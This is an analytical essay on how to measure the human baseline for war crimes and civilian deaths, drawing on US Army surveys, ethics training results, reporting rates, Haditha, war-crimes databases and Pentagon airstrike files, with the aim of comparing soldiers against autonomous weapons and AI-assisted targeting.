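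Combat exposure varied widely between companies. The Army counted how many of 33 combat experiences each soldier had been through, and company averages ranged from about 1 to more than 20. A soldier's company explained 45% of the variation in exposure. If combat drives violations, the human baseline must also differ greatly between companies, so an overall average describes few of them well.

Combat eased between the two surveys. For the Army's standard soldier, the chance of having come under attack or ambush fell from 66% to 52%, and of the 33 experiences, eleven became significantly rarer and none became more common. Violations should have become rarer too, but soldiers reported about as many as before. Perhaps something else got worse at the same time. Or combat may have less effect of its own than the comparisons between soldiers suggest, partly because soldiers who see combat are also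 more likely to meet civilians in tense circumstances.

### The dispute over post-traumatic stress

News stories and defence lawyers have sometimes blamed atrocities on post-traumatic stress disorder, and the Army's surveys gave this some support. In 2007, among standard soldiers who spent the same number of hours off base, 19.1% of those who screened positive for depression, anxiety or acute stress reported needlessly damaging property, compared with 9.9% of the rest.

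But hours off base don't measure combat directly, and combat causes both stress and opportunities for abuse. Warner and colleagues separated the two in a 2008 survey of 421 soldiers from one brigade. Of the 42 who screened positive for PTSD, 8 had needlessly damaged property or hit or kicked someone, compared with 20 of the other 379. The odds of mistreatment were thus 4.22 times as high for those who screened positive. Adjusting for combat, depression, rank, age and other factors reduced that ratio to 1.00, which means the two groups had the same odds.

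Combat exposure remained a clear predictor of mistreatment. Each extra point on a scale from 0 to 45 raised the odds by about 7%. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week off base scored 11 points higher on average than those who spent less, a gap that roughly doubles the odds.

Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*. They estimated how strongly each factor was associated with unethical conduct after accounting for the others, using a coefficient called beta, where 0 means no relationship. Aggression had a beta of 0.30, witnessing atrocities 0.14, fighting 0.13 and PTSD only 0.04.

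The evidence is good enough to reject PTSD as the main explanation. Most of the soldiers in Warner and colleagues' sample who admitted mistreating someone did not screen positive for PTSD, and most of those who screened positive reported no mistreatment. But the evidence doesn't show that PTSD has no effect. Only 28 soldiers in that sample admitted mistreatment, too few to separate several overlapping causes precisely, and depression came very close to being a significant predictor even after adjustment. PTSD can also make people more aggressive, and if it leads to violations that way, Wilk and colleagues' analysis hides part of its effect by holding aggression constant.

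Aggression is the more interesting result for Arkin's argument because he lists anger among the causes of war crimes that engineers could leave out of a robot. Aggression is closely related to anger, and it has the strongest link with misconduct here. But this is only a correlation, and it concerns cursing, breaking things and hitting people, which are not the acts an autonomous weapon would be most likely to commit.

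### Ninety minutes of training

After the 2006 survey, the Army's researchers recommended training in battlefield ethics. By the 2007 survey, no systematic programme existed and soldiers' answers had barely changed, so the general commanding one division in Iraq ordered a training programme. The division's psychiatrist led a team that included a lawyer, a doctor, a personnel officer and a chaplain, and they designed a session of 60 to 90 minutes.

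Soldiers had complained about PowerPoint briefings, so the team built the session around clips from war films. After a scene from *Platoon* in which a unit searches a village following a firefight, the group discussed stress, excessive force and warning signs such as cursing civilians or killing animals. After a clip from *Black Hawk Down*, they discussed how to tell whether a child is a combatant. Other scenes introduced looting, treatment of the wounded, the rules of engagement and reporting of violations. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates from the same script, until everyone had taken part.

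Warner and colleagues assessed the programme in a brigade of about 3,500 soldiers on a 15-month tour. Their "before" figures came from the 397 members of the brigade who had answered the 2007 survey, three to four months into the tour. In this brigade, unlike most of the others, the Army had picked individuals at random within the chosen companies. The training ran from 11 December 2007 to 30 January 2008. Three to four months later the researchers picked 500 soldiers at random, 25 from each of 20 companies, and 421 of them completed an anonymous questionnaire.

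The last column of the table gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Answer | Before (397) | After (421) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants | 29.7% | 20.7% | 0.004 |
| Needlessly damaged property | 13.6% | 5.0% | below 0.0001 |
| Needlessly hit or kicked a noncombatant | 6.1% | 3.3% | 0.093 |
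| Saw a unit member mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% | 0.0007 |
| Unit ignored the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% | 0.724 |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% | below 0.0001 |

After the training, reports of property damage fell by almost two-thirds. Reports of hitting and kicking fell by nearly half, from 24 soldiers to 14, but numbers that small are compatible with anything from a fall of about 70% to a slight rise. The share of soldiers who thought torture was acceptable to save a soldier's life fell from 38.8% to 27.3%.

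### Did the training cause the change?

The main weakness is the lack of a control group. Every brigade in the division had the training, and Warner and colleagues say a randomised trial was not possible in a war zone. Because the forms were anonymous, they also couldn't trace how any individual's answers changed.

Refusals are unlikely to explain the result. Of the 500 soldiers drawn for the second survey, 79 did not take part. The worst offenders may have been among them, but 47 of the 79 would need to have damaged property to bring the rate for all 500 back up to 13.6%.

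Dishonesty is harder to dismiss. Soldiers learned in the training what their leaders wanted, and some may have answered accordingly afterwards. Warner and colleagues reply that the forms were equally anonymous both times and that months had passed since the sessions. Those precautions reduce a soldier's fear of punishment more than they reduce the wish to give a respectable answer, and after the training more soldiers would have known which answer that was.

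The fighting may also have died down. Soldiers answered the combat questions for their whole tour, which gave the second group about seven more months of possible exposure than the first. Yet 51% of the second group had come under attack or ambush, against 50% of the first. Unless the same half of the brigade kept getting attacked, the later months were probably calmer. The second survey asked about conduct only in the latest three months, so a lull would have reduced violations even if the training had no effect. Warner and colleagues instead treat the similar combat figures as a sign that the groups were comparable.

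Time on tour is another rival explanation, though it is weaker than it looks. In the 2007 survey, reported violations declined after the ninth month of a tour, and combat did not account for the decline. The brigade was about eleven months into its tour at the second survey. But soldiers in the 2007 survey answered for their whole tour, so a soldier's total could not fall as the tour went on. The decline must come from differences between units that arrived at different times, or from soldiers who forgot or became less willing to admit what they had done. Warner and colleagues also cite a further analysis of the 2007 data in which longer time in Iraq was associated with more violations overall.

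The training probably did some good, though the raw figures may overstate how much. Soldiers' answers improved on what they had done themselves, what they had seen others do and what they would report. The researchers surveyed the brigade only once afterwards, so it is unknown how long the improvement lasted.

Even a modest effect would matter for comparisons with machines, because it would mean that a short training session can change the human baseline. A robot that needlessly damaged property half as often as this brigade did before the training would have a rate of 6.8% in the survey's terms, which is lower than the untrained soldiers' 13.6% but higher than the trained soldiers' 5.0%. Warner and colleagues also supply some of the evidence that Sharkey's case for better training lacked, from a programme that needed little more than soldiers' time and a few film clips.

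### Vietnam, later wars and other armies

The Iraq surveys have one clear advantage over the Vietnam study that Arkin cites, which grouped veterans who had seen atrocities with those who had committed them. Answers from Warner's brigade show how much that grouping can matter. Before the training, 24 of the 397 soldiers (6.1%) said they had needlessly hit or kicked a noncombatant, and 34 said they had seen a member of their unit mistreat one. Combining the two answers would give between 34 soldiers (8.6%), if everyone in the first group was also in the second, and 58 (14.6%), if the groups did not overlap.

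The same overlap makes it harder to interpret Wilk and colleagues' finding that witnessing atrocities is correlated with unethical conduct. Seeing abuse may teach soldiers that it is acceptable. But a soldier who joins in a beating also witnesses it, so part of the correlation may come from counting one event twice.

According to the U.S. Army Medical Command's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) VI Operation Iraqi Freedom 07-09* (2009), the Army finally chose platoons at random for its 2009 survey in Iraq, and collected 1,260 forms from combat units and 1,182 from support units. That sample could have given a better estimate of how common violations were, but the report has no section on unethical behaviour.

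Figures from outside the US Army are scarce. The nearest comparison is with the Marines in the 2006 survey, who came from the same country and fought in the same war. Of the Marines, 38% agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, compared with 47% of soldiers, but the Army's own analysts warn that attitudes are only weakly linked to behaviour. When Warner and colleagues searched military and medical reports published from 1970 to 2007, they found little data on what leads soldiers to commit violations. They also knew of no other systematic assessment of ethics training in any army, although NATO had begun work on a programme for its members in 2009. An advocate who wants to compare a robot with British, Israeli or Ukrainian troops would therefore have to use a baseline from Americans in Iraq, who fought under different rules and against a different enemy.

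## How often soldiers report one another

The surveys record what soldiers admit about themselves, but official records of violations usually depend on someone else coming forward. In a war zone, the most likely witness is another soldier. In 2006 and 2007, the US Army also asked its troops in Iraq whether they would report a member of their own unit. By the Army's later count, fewer than half said they would do so even if that person had killed a civilian.

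### What soldiers said they would do

For each type of offence, Warner and colleagues published the share of soldiers who agreed or strongly agreed that they would report a unit member for it.

| Offence | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 44% | 41% |
| Stealing from a noncombatant | 38% | 34% |
| Not following general orders | 37% | 35% |
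| Mistreating a noncombatant | 36% | 34% |
| Violating the rules of engagement | 36% | 35% |
| Unnecessarily destroying private property | 31% | 30% |

The seriousness of the offence made little difference to soldiers' willingness to report it. In 2006, the share willing to report a fellow soldier was only 13 percentage points higher for injuring or killing an innocent person than for needlessly destroying property. Soldiers were also slightly more willing to report theft than mistreatment.

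The wording may explain some of this. The Army asked about injuring and killing in the same question and did not mention intent, so some soldiers may have pictured an accidental shooting at a checkpoint. Soldiers could also give a neutral answer, and the table counts only those who agreed. The other 56% in 2006 include soldiers who were undecided as well as those who would have kept quiet.

Soldiers' willingness to report one another fell slightly between the surveys. For the Army's standard soldier, it fell from 45.5% to 41.2% for injuring or killing and from 38.9% to 34.8% for theft, according to the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008). The other four changes could easily be due to chance. Over the same year, the share of soldiers who thought their ethics training was adequate rose from 76.8% to 79.9%, but willingness to report did not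 rise with it.

The Army's researchers suspected that the reason was closeness among soldiers. Unit morale was higher in 2007, and the researchers were not surprised that soldiers who had bonded during a deployment were reluctant to report one another. Warner and colleagues cite an analysis consistent with this, which found that soldiers who had been in Iraq longer were less willing to report mistreatment. But longer tours also bring more combat, and more incidents that a soldier might not want investigated.

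### Was it 55% or 44%?

Warner and colleagues give 581 of 1,320 soldiers (44%) in the 2006 survey as willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. People who quote the survey usually give a higher figure for soldiers. Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, gave 55% for soldiers and 40% for Marines. *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (Jelinek, 2007) put the figure for soldiers at a little more than half.

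Both figures describe the same survey of 1,320 soldiers, so the gap between them doesn't come from different samples. They also seem to use the same threshold. *The Importance of Combat Ethics Training* (Clark, 2009) reproduces a slide from an April 2007 briefing to the head of the Marine Corps, in which the 55% includes everyone who agreed or strongly agreed. Adjusting for sex, rank and time in Iraq doesn't close the gap either, since the Army's adjusted figure for 2006 is 45.5%.

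Blank answers might explain the discrepancy, though this is a guess. If 264 soldiers skipped the question, the 581 who agreed would be 55% of those who answered and 44% of the whole sample.

The 44% is the safer figure to use, because it comes with a count and the Army's later analysis roughly agrees with it. Comparing the 55% with the 41% from 2007 makes willingness appear to fall by 14 points in a year, when the like-for-like fall was about 3 points. The Marines' 40% has no recalculated version, so it is unclear how much they differed from soldiers. Time's *If War Is Hell…* used the 55% and 40% to suggest that soldiers are more loyal to their institution and Marines to each other, but a single survey with an unexplained 11-point discrepancy is weak evidence for that.

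### Saying, seeing and acting

Soldiers may say they would report a comrade without ever having seen anything to report. In the brigade that Warner and colleagues studied, 165 of 397 soldiers (41.6%) said before their ethics training that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Only 34 (8.6%) had seen a unit member mistreat a noncombatant, and 20 (5.0%) had stopped one from doing so.

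These figures don't establish that 59% of witnesses (20 divided by 34) intervened. A soldier who grabbed a comrade's arm before the blow landed may have answered that he had stopped mistreatment but never witnessed any. Another may have watched four beatings and stopped a fifth, which would put him in both groups even though he intervened only once. Similarly, 12 soldiers had seen mistreatment after the training and 12 had stopped it, but this doesn't show that every witness intervened.

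Stopping a comrade is also different from reporting him. A sergeant who pulls a private off a prisoner prevents harm, but he may then consider the matter settled and leave no record of the violation. Warner and colleagues' tables don't show how many soldiers had made a report, so nobody can check the stated willingness against behaviour. Actual reporting was probably rarer than the answers suggest, because reporting a member of one's own squad can have serious consequences that ticking a box on an anonymous form does not.

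The ethics training raised the share of soldiers who said they would report an injury or killing from 41.6% to 64.4%. More than a third still did not agree after it that they would.

### Why soldiers keep quiet

In 2013 a Pentagon advisory panel of retired commanders, lawyers and law enforcement officials reviewed how the military handled crimes against civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan. Time quotes the panel's four possible reasons for not reporting such crimes: a feeling that the act was justified, fear for one's career, loyalty, and ignorance.

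Loyalty can discourage soldiers from reporting one another because they depend on their squad to keep them alive, and the person they report may be covering them the next day. The Defense Legal Policy Board's *Report of the Subcommittee on Military Justice in Combat Zones* (2013) describes small-unit loyalty as potentially "a powerful inducement not to report". It also describes service members as the most important source of information about civilian casualties, ahead of local people, charities and the press. If both points are right, the military relies most on the witnesses with the strongest reasons to stay silent.

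A soldier who thinks a shooting was justified may not report it, and he doesn't think of this as hiding anything. He may have watched a comrade fire on a car that didn't slow down and concluded that he would have done the same. This kind of silence probably keeps a larger share of doubtful cases than of flagrant ones out of the record.

Some soldiers described a fear of investigation when the Army's researchers interviewed 53 of them in small groups in late 2007. One had shot a man in December, left because of an injury, and returned two or three months later to find the paperwork still unfinished. Another said that soldiers now hesitated before firing because they feared going to jail. The panel thought soldiers would report more readily if they trusted investigators to be impartial and to clear people who had done nothing wrong. In Warner and colleagues' training, leaders likewise told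 soldiers that an investigation could also provide reassurance that everyone had acted properly.

Ignorance can mean not knowing how to respond or not knowing that anyone was hurt. Before the training, 30% of the brigade said they had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond. Time quotes a case of the second kind from the panel's report. American forces in Afghanistan shot at a man planting a bomb, and a local official told them they had injured a civilian four blocks away. The unit was sceptical until its members walked the area and found that a round had ricocheted. That shot was lawful, but soldiers could miss the harm from an unlawful one in the same way.

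Sometimes the witnesses took part in the killing. Clark describes an alleged killing of captured insurgents in Fallujah in November 2004. The government learned of it only after a squad member applied for a job with the Secret Service and admitted his part during a lie-detector test. A civilian jury acquitted the squad's former sergeant. In another case Clark describes, Marines killed an unarmed Iraqi man, staged a firefight, and left a rifle and a shovel beside the body. If nobody had talked, the record would have shown that the Marines lawfully killed a man who was burying a bomb.

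These reasons affect some units and crimes more than others. Multiplying every unit's recorded violations by the same factor will therefore overcorrect for some and undercorrect for others. A close-knit platoon in heavy fighting may commit more violations than an average platoon and have a smaller share of them recorded.

### Haditha

On 19 November 2005, in the Iraqi town of Haditha, a roadside bomb killed one Marine and wounded two others. Marines from the same squad shot five people who had been in a car near the explosion and then attacked several nearby houses. They killed 24 Iraqis, including women and children.

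According to the Pentagon panel, the battalion commander did not report the events accurately or promptly. The government alleged that he also failed to investigate them. Time magazine first reported the killings, in March 2006, four months after they happened. Many Marines and officers could have disclosed what happened before then.

Clark writes that prosecutors charged eight Marines with offences ranging from murder to failing to report a violation. Four faced murder charges, according to the Pulitzer Center's *The War Crimes That the Military Buried* (2024), an article by the reporters behind the podcast *In the Dark*. Three of those four cases ended without a conviction. The fourth defendant, squad leader Frank Wuterich, pleaded guilty to negligent dereliction of duty six years after the killings. A judge reduced his rank, and he did not go to prison. His lawyer called the sentence "essentially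 a parking ticket". The battalion commander had to retire but received no criminal punishment. Stars and Stripes confirms that Wuterich's was the only conviction.

Haditha appears in official records as 24 deaths, one investigation, eight people charged, or one conviction for dereliction, depending on which event is counted. No one was convicted of killing, so a human baseline built from convictions for unlawful killing would count Haditha as zero.

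The panel did not judge the outcome, but it noted that failures to report are hard to punish when the duty to report is unclear. It also recommended raising the maximum penalty for negligent dereliction, which was three months' confinement.

### The war-crimes database

The *In the Dark* reporters wanted to know whether Haditha was typical. Since 1974, after the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the Defense Department has required each military branch to keep a central collection of war-crimes reports. When the reporters asked for these collections, they got very little. The Department of the Navy, which includes the Marines, replied that it had found its depository, which contained no records.

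The reporters spent four years suing for documents and searching news archives, human-rights reports and detainee-abuse files obtained by a civil liberties group. They assembled 781 cases of possible war crimes in Iraq and Afghanistan after September 2001 that the military had investigated, with more than 1,800 alleged victims. The count includes violence by American service members and deaths in American custody, but excludes drone strikes and non-violent offences such as the theft of artefacts.

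Investigators dismissed at least 65% of the cases because they did not believe a crime had occurred. In 151 cases, or 19%, they found probable cause to believe that a crime, a breach of the rules of engagement or an unjustified use of force had occurred. The remaining cases, up to 16%, had no clear result.

The 151 cases involved 572 alleged perpetrators, of whom 130 were convicted. Commanders dealt with many of the others themselves, through reprimands, extra duties or demotion. Fewer than one in five alleged perpetrators appear to have received any confinement, and the median sentence was eight months.

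A dismissal doesn't prove that an allegation was false. Some soldiers came home and told partners, health workers or job interviewers that they had murdered civilians or prisoners, but investigators could not substantiate their claims. Investigators also judged many checkpoint shootings acceptable. Some of these decisions were surely right, since evidence is hard to collect in a war zone and people do make false accusations. But nobody can tell from the database how many were right.

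The Pentagon panel was more positive about military justice, finding that, with rare exceptions, the system had dealt fairly and efficiently with service members accused of offences in combat. The two findings are compatible because the panel mainly assessed how well the system worked and whether it protected the rights of the accused. A court can treat every defendant fairly and still convict few guilty people if witnesses stay silent and the evidence is thousands of miles away.

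The database could include only crimes that somebody had reported and the military had investigated. Cases that ended in dismissal or acquittal were exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the military had often destroyed the files. The military keeps conviction records longer, so the count of convictions is probably close to complete, but the figure of 781 is certainly too low. Some entries also combine several incidents involving roughly the same people, so even a complete database would not give the number of crimes.

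### Australian and British inquiries

Two American allies held special inquiries into their own forces in Afghanistan. In November 2020 a four-year Australian inquiry under Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general, reported credible information that special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people. It implicated 25 current or former personnel, some as accessories, and found that some soldiers had planted weapons or radios on bodies to make killings look lawful. Australian authorities first charged a former soldier with murder in March 2023, over a death in 2012.

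An analyst who calculated an Australian baseline from convictions in 2015 would have counted none of those 39 deaths. The inquiry's figure is based on credible information, which is a lower standard than proof in court, so it is not interchangeable with a count of convictions.

In an investigation called Operation Northmoor, British military police examined more than 600 alleged offences in Afghanistan, but it ended without a prosecution. In December 2022 the government announced a public inquiry under a senior judge, Charles Haddon-Cave. Its task was to establish whether special forces had unlawfully killed people during night raids between 2010 and 2013, and whether the military police had investigated properly. Until such an inquiry succeeds, the lack of prosecutions could mean either that there were few crimes or that the investigation was poor.

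### How many crimes the record misses

Suppose comrades report 40% of soldiers' crimes, and 35% of those reports survive investigation. The record then holds 14% of crimes, so u in the under-reporting formula is 0.14, and the true number of crimes is about seven times the recorded number (1 ÷ 0.14). If a robot committed crimes at the same rate as the soldiers but every one was recorded, it would appear to commit about seven times as many crimes as they do.

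The 40% is similar to the survey answers, and the 35% is the share of database cases that investigators did not clearly dismiss, but neither is the right quantity for the calculation.

The 40% figure is the weaker of the two. The survey measures the share of soldiers who say they would report a crime, but the calculation requires the share of crimes that someone reports. If three comrades see a crime and each has an independent 40% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If the only witnesses took part, the chance may be close to zero. Using 78% in the calculation makes the true number of crimes about 3.7 times the recorded number, while using 10% makes it about 29 times.

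The calculation also treats every dismissed report as a real crime. Suppose investigators uphold 35 of 100 reports. If the other 65 were also genuine, the 100 reported crimes are 40% of a true total of 250, which is 7.1 times the 35 on record. If all 65 were false, the 35 genuine reports are 40% of a true total of about 88, which is 2.5 times the number on record. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, assuming the 35 upheld reports were correct.

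Even the 35% is a high estimate, because it includes cases with no clear result. If only the 19% with probable cause count as upheld, the record contains less than 8% of crimes and the multiplier rises to about 13. The database also includes accusations from detainees and other civilians, which investigators may have dismissed more readily than soldiers' reports. The sevenfold figure illustrates how losses at each stage multiply and is not an estimate of American war crimes.

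### Records, surveys and machine logs

A researcher comparing soldiers with an autonomous weapon would probably have official records or surveys for the soldiers and electronic logs for the machine, and each of these sources measures something different.

| Source | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Official records | Cases that someone reported and the military investigated or upheld | Unreported crimes, and genuine ones that investigators dismissed |
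| Anonymous surveys | Soldiers who admit to an act at least once | Repeated acts, false denials, and acts the Army did not ask about |
| Machine logs | Actions the machine took, and what its software took the target to be | Whether the target was lawful, unless someone checks |

Even for soldiers alone, the gap between surveys and records is very large. In the 2006 and 2007 surveys, 215 of 3,515 soldiers admitted needlessly hitting or kicking a noncombatant. The *In the Dark* database has 781 cases for all American forces in both wars. Two modest samples therefore produced more than a quarter as many admissions as the database has cases, although many of these acts would have been too minor for a criminal investigation. No single factor can convert one source's figures into the other's, because the surveys count people and mostly cover lesser abuse, while the database counts cases and includes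 murder.

Machine logs can miss violations, although they look like the most objective of the three. An autonomous weapon could store the time, place and camera image of every shot, and it has no comrades to protect. But if its software mistakes a pipe for a rifle, the log will record an attack on an armed man. The violation enters the record only if a person reviews the images, finds out who was killed and decides that the attack was unlawful. That person would probably work for the military that deployed the weapon, and might be as forgiving of its mistakes as investigators were of checkpoint shootings.

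Detailed logs could also make the machine look worse than soldiers. A reviewer with complete footage might find hundreds of small breaches of the rules of engagement, the kind that soldiers also commit but nobody reports. Suppose reviewers recognise 30% of a robot's unlawful attacks, while official records include only 14% of the soldiers'. A robot that commits unlawful attacks as often as the soldiers would then appear to commit them about twice as often. If reviewers recognised only 7%, the same robot would appear to commit them half as often.

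## Civilians killed by mistake rather than by crime

Soldiers who obey every rule can still kill civilians, and surveys of misconduct and records of war crimes leave out most of those deaths. Armed forces kill civilians in three main ways:

- Deliberate unlawful killing: a soldier shoots someone he knows to be a civilian or a prisoner.
- Mistaken attacks: troops are wrong about who or what is there. They take a farmer for a gunman, or don't realise that a family is asleep in the building they bomb.
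- Accepted deaths: a commander expects an attack on a lawful target to kill civilians, and judges that the number is proportionate to the military advantage.

The Army's surveys in Iraq were about misconduct, which includes killing civilians deliberately but not killing them by mistake. Their questions to soldiers covered only abuse less serious than killing.

Some attacks that governments call mistakes could be war crimes. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) shows that several international courts have found criminal intent where someone was reckless. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 staff and patients. The US military disciplined sixteen people but concluded that none had committed a war crime. An analyst counting crimes would have to decide whether to accept that conclusion.

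### How often mistakes are the cause

No study seems to divide a war's civilian deaths among all three. The best evidence on mistakes comes from Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, an American military research organisation. According to CNA (2018), misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Soldiers also misidentify each other. Friendly fire accounted for 17% of American casualties in the major fighting in Iraq in 2003, and presumably very little of it was malicious.

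*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 incidents from several wars. American commanders in Afghanistan had assumed that civilians died because they were close to a genuine target, but incidents kept rising despite the precautions they introduced between 2006 and 2008. In about half of the incidents, the attackers had mistaken a civilian for a legitimate target. A more accurate bomb would not prevent these deaths, because it would still be aimed at a civilian.

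Lewis and Ilachinski also found that in most incidents, nobody expected civilian harm when deciding to attack. Deaths that commanders expected and accepted therefore appear to be a minority of the reviewed cases. Such deaths may be under-represented, though, because a commander who has already approved some civilian deaths has less reason to report them as an incident.

Some mistakes came from procedures. At checkpoints, soldiers used green lasers to warn drivers to stop, but drivers took green to mean "go", and soldiers fired on them when they kept coming. A robot with the same laser would have confused the same drivers, although it could have risked waiting longer before shooting.

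Armed forces can also make fewer mistakes without replacing people with machines. After new guidance on air strikes and checkpoints in Afghanistan, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. Their organization, CNA, helped develop those changes, so it was partly assessing its own work. If the figure is right, the human baseline for accidental deaths can fall quickly, as the baseline for misconduct apparently did after the Army's ethics training.

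### The Pentagon files

*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation, provides the most detailed public evidence on American air strikes. The newspaper used freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 confidential military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had accepted 216 of the 1,311 reports as "credible", meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians.

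Reporters then visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen that the military had dismissed or not yet assessed. In 35 of the credible cases they found the exact place, along with survivors and witnesses, and checked deaths against death certificates, identity papers and hospital records.

The military counted 1,417 civilian deaths in the air campaign against ISIS. Khan concluded that the true toll was far higher, partly because the military had dismissed genuine reports. The full article, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, describes a January 2017 strike in Mosul that killed 16 civilians. Assessors rejected the report of these deaths after watching 82 seconds of video that showed no civilians, and the Pentagon did not acknowledge the deaths until 2020. Across all 1,311 assessments, investigators visited one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two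 cases.

The military also undercounted deaths in cases it accepted. Where journalists or charities had already investigated on the ground, its figures roughly matched theirs. Elsewhere the reporters found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had, which puts u, the recorded share, at a little over half. That share can be much lower for a single strike. In July 2016 American forces bombed houses in Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet, where some 200 villagers had gathered for safety. The military estimated that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died, but the reporters documented more than 120 deaths, so u was at most 0.2.

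Doubling 1,417 wouldn't give the true total, because the reporters reached only some of the sites and nobody knows how many of the dismissed reports were genuine.

Khan also sorted the cases by cause. The causes overlap, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | In the Pentagon's records | At the sites reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Troops misidentified civilians as enemies | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of casualties |
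| Troops failed to detect civilians | About a fifth of cases | 37% of cases, nearly three-quarters of casualties |
| The strike set off other explosives | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |
| Civilians entered the area after the weapon was fired | More than half of cases, 10% of casualties | Not given |

The 4% for misidentification is hard to reconcile with Lewis's finding of about half in Afghanistan. Some of the gap may be real, because his Afghan cases included ground operations as well as air strikes. But an air force with few troops on the ground will often not learn that people it killed as fighters were civilians. Lewis and a colleague warned in 2018 that military reports would undercount misidentification for this reason. The higher share at the sites reporters visited supports their warning.

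None of the assessments contained a finding of wrongdoing, and only one mentioned a possible violation of the rules of engagement. An analyst using these files to build a baseline of crimes would count at most one, even though the files describe hundreds of civilian deaths.

### One mistaken strike, step by step

On 13 January 2017, an American air strike hit a building in East Mosul where three families were sheltering. Accounts of the strike come from the military's chat log, its later review and a survivor.

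The crew first saw a man on a rooftop with a rifle beside him. He fired it, and two other men joined him. The crew were probably right that he was a fighter, and a machine might well have classified him the same way.

A man then ran into a building and out again, and the team judged that ISIS was using it. The team's expectations probably influenced this judgment. Fighters may have used the building, but ISIS had also ordered the families into it. An autonomous weapon would make the same mistake if its designers had taught it to treat a building that fighters enter as a military position.

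The next step was to check for civilians. The crew typed in how many men, women and children they had seen, but the military has redacted the count. The information was poor because overhead cameras can't see through roofs, and a weapon relying on the same video would have the same problem. Teams also carried out these strikes within minutes or hours, with much less checking than for planned strikes.

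Part of the reason for that haste was that Iraqi troops were only 120 metres away. Using a robot that didn't need to protect itself wouldn't have removed the pressure, because the people in danger were allies on the ground, while the American controller and aircrew were typing from Erbil and Doha. Duck of Minerva quotes another of Lewis's findings, that drone attacks in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as attacks by manned aircraft. The drones may have flown different missions, but keeping their crews out of danger evidently wasn't enough to protect civilians.

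The first bomb malfunctioned and only partly destroyed the building. The drone followed men running away, then returned and hit the building again. Military reviewers later found that the footage showed four adults and four children moving inside after the first strike. They said the drone's angle had obscured the view. A machine had the best chance of doing better here, because software can watch the whole image while a crew concentrates on fleeing men. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that raises an alarm when extra people appear near a target. It would have worked only if the children were clear enough in the live video.

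There was also excitement. Someone wrote in a message that the area was "poppin", and Khan describes the crew as gleeful at getting to fire. A machine wouldn't have felt that excitement, but the other faults could have caused the families' deaths without it. Near the end, someone typed "looks like children as well". The military accepted that eight civilians had died and ordered no further investigation.

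### Crimes and deaths can rank a machine differently

A robot could commit no atrocities and still kill more civilians than soldiers do. The opposite is possible as well. These invented figures show civilian deaths per thousand operations:

| | Deliberate unlawful killings | Deaths by mistake | Accepted deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 2 | 20 | 8 | 30 |
| Machine A | 0 | 32 | 8 | 40 |
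| Machine B | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |

Machine A never kills a prisoner, but it often mistakes tools for rifles. Its rate ratio is 0 for deliberate unlawful killings and 1.33 for all civilian deaths. Machine B recognises people well, but it obeys orders to attack captives. It has twice the soldiers' rate of unlawful killing and two-thirds of their rate of civilian deaths.

If the mistakes were lawful, Machine A would pass Arkin's 2010 test of obeying the laws of war but fail his 2020 test of noncombatant casualties. The Iraq surveys can't show which machine is better, because they don't cover the 28 deaths in the soldiers' row that nobody intended as a crime.

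The number of accepted deaths could also rise above 8. Lewis told Khan that American forces used precise weapons to make attacks they might previously have ruled out, such as those in city streets, and that "we don't use them to buy down risk for civilians". Commanders might use a more accurate machine in the same way. Their forecasts can also be wrong. In 2015 American planners predicted that bombing a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, would kill no civilians. The explosives inside blew up, and as many as 70 people died.

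Another weakness of death counts is that a few disasters can dominate them. In 2026 the Pentagon acknowledged killing more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). That is about a tenth of the official toll for the whole campaign against ISIS.

### Errors in AI-assisted targeting

Fully autonomous weapons have no public record comparable to the Pentagon files. The closest evidence is about software that helps people choose targets, such as Israel's Lavender, which has a reported error rate of 10%. The American equivalent grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to pick out objects in video and images.

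Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. On those figures, the software made two and a half times as many errors. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. People also see less well in fog, but there is no matching figure for them.

The data date from 2024 or earlier, so they may understate what current software can do. They also measure accuracy rather than danger to civilians. Overlooking a camouflaged tank and mistaking a school bus for a tank both lower accuracy, but only the second mistake puts children at risk.

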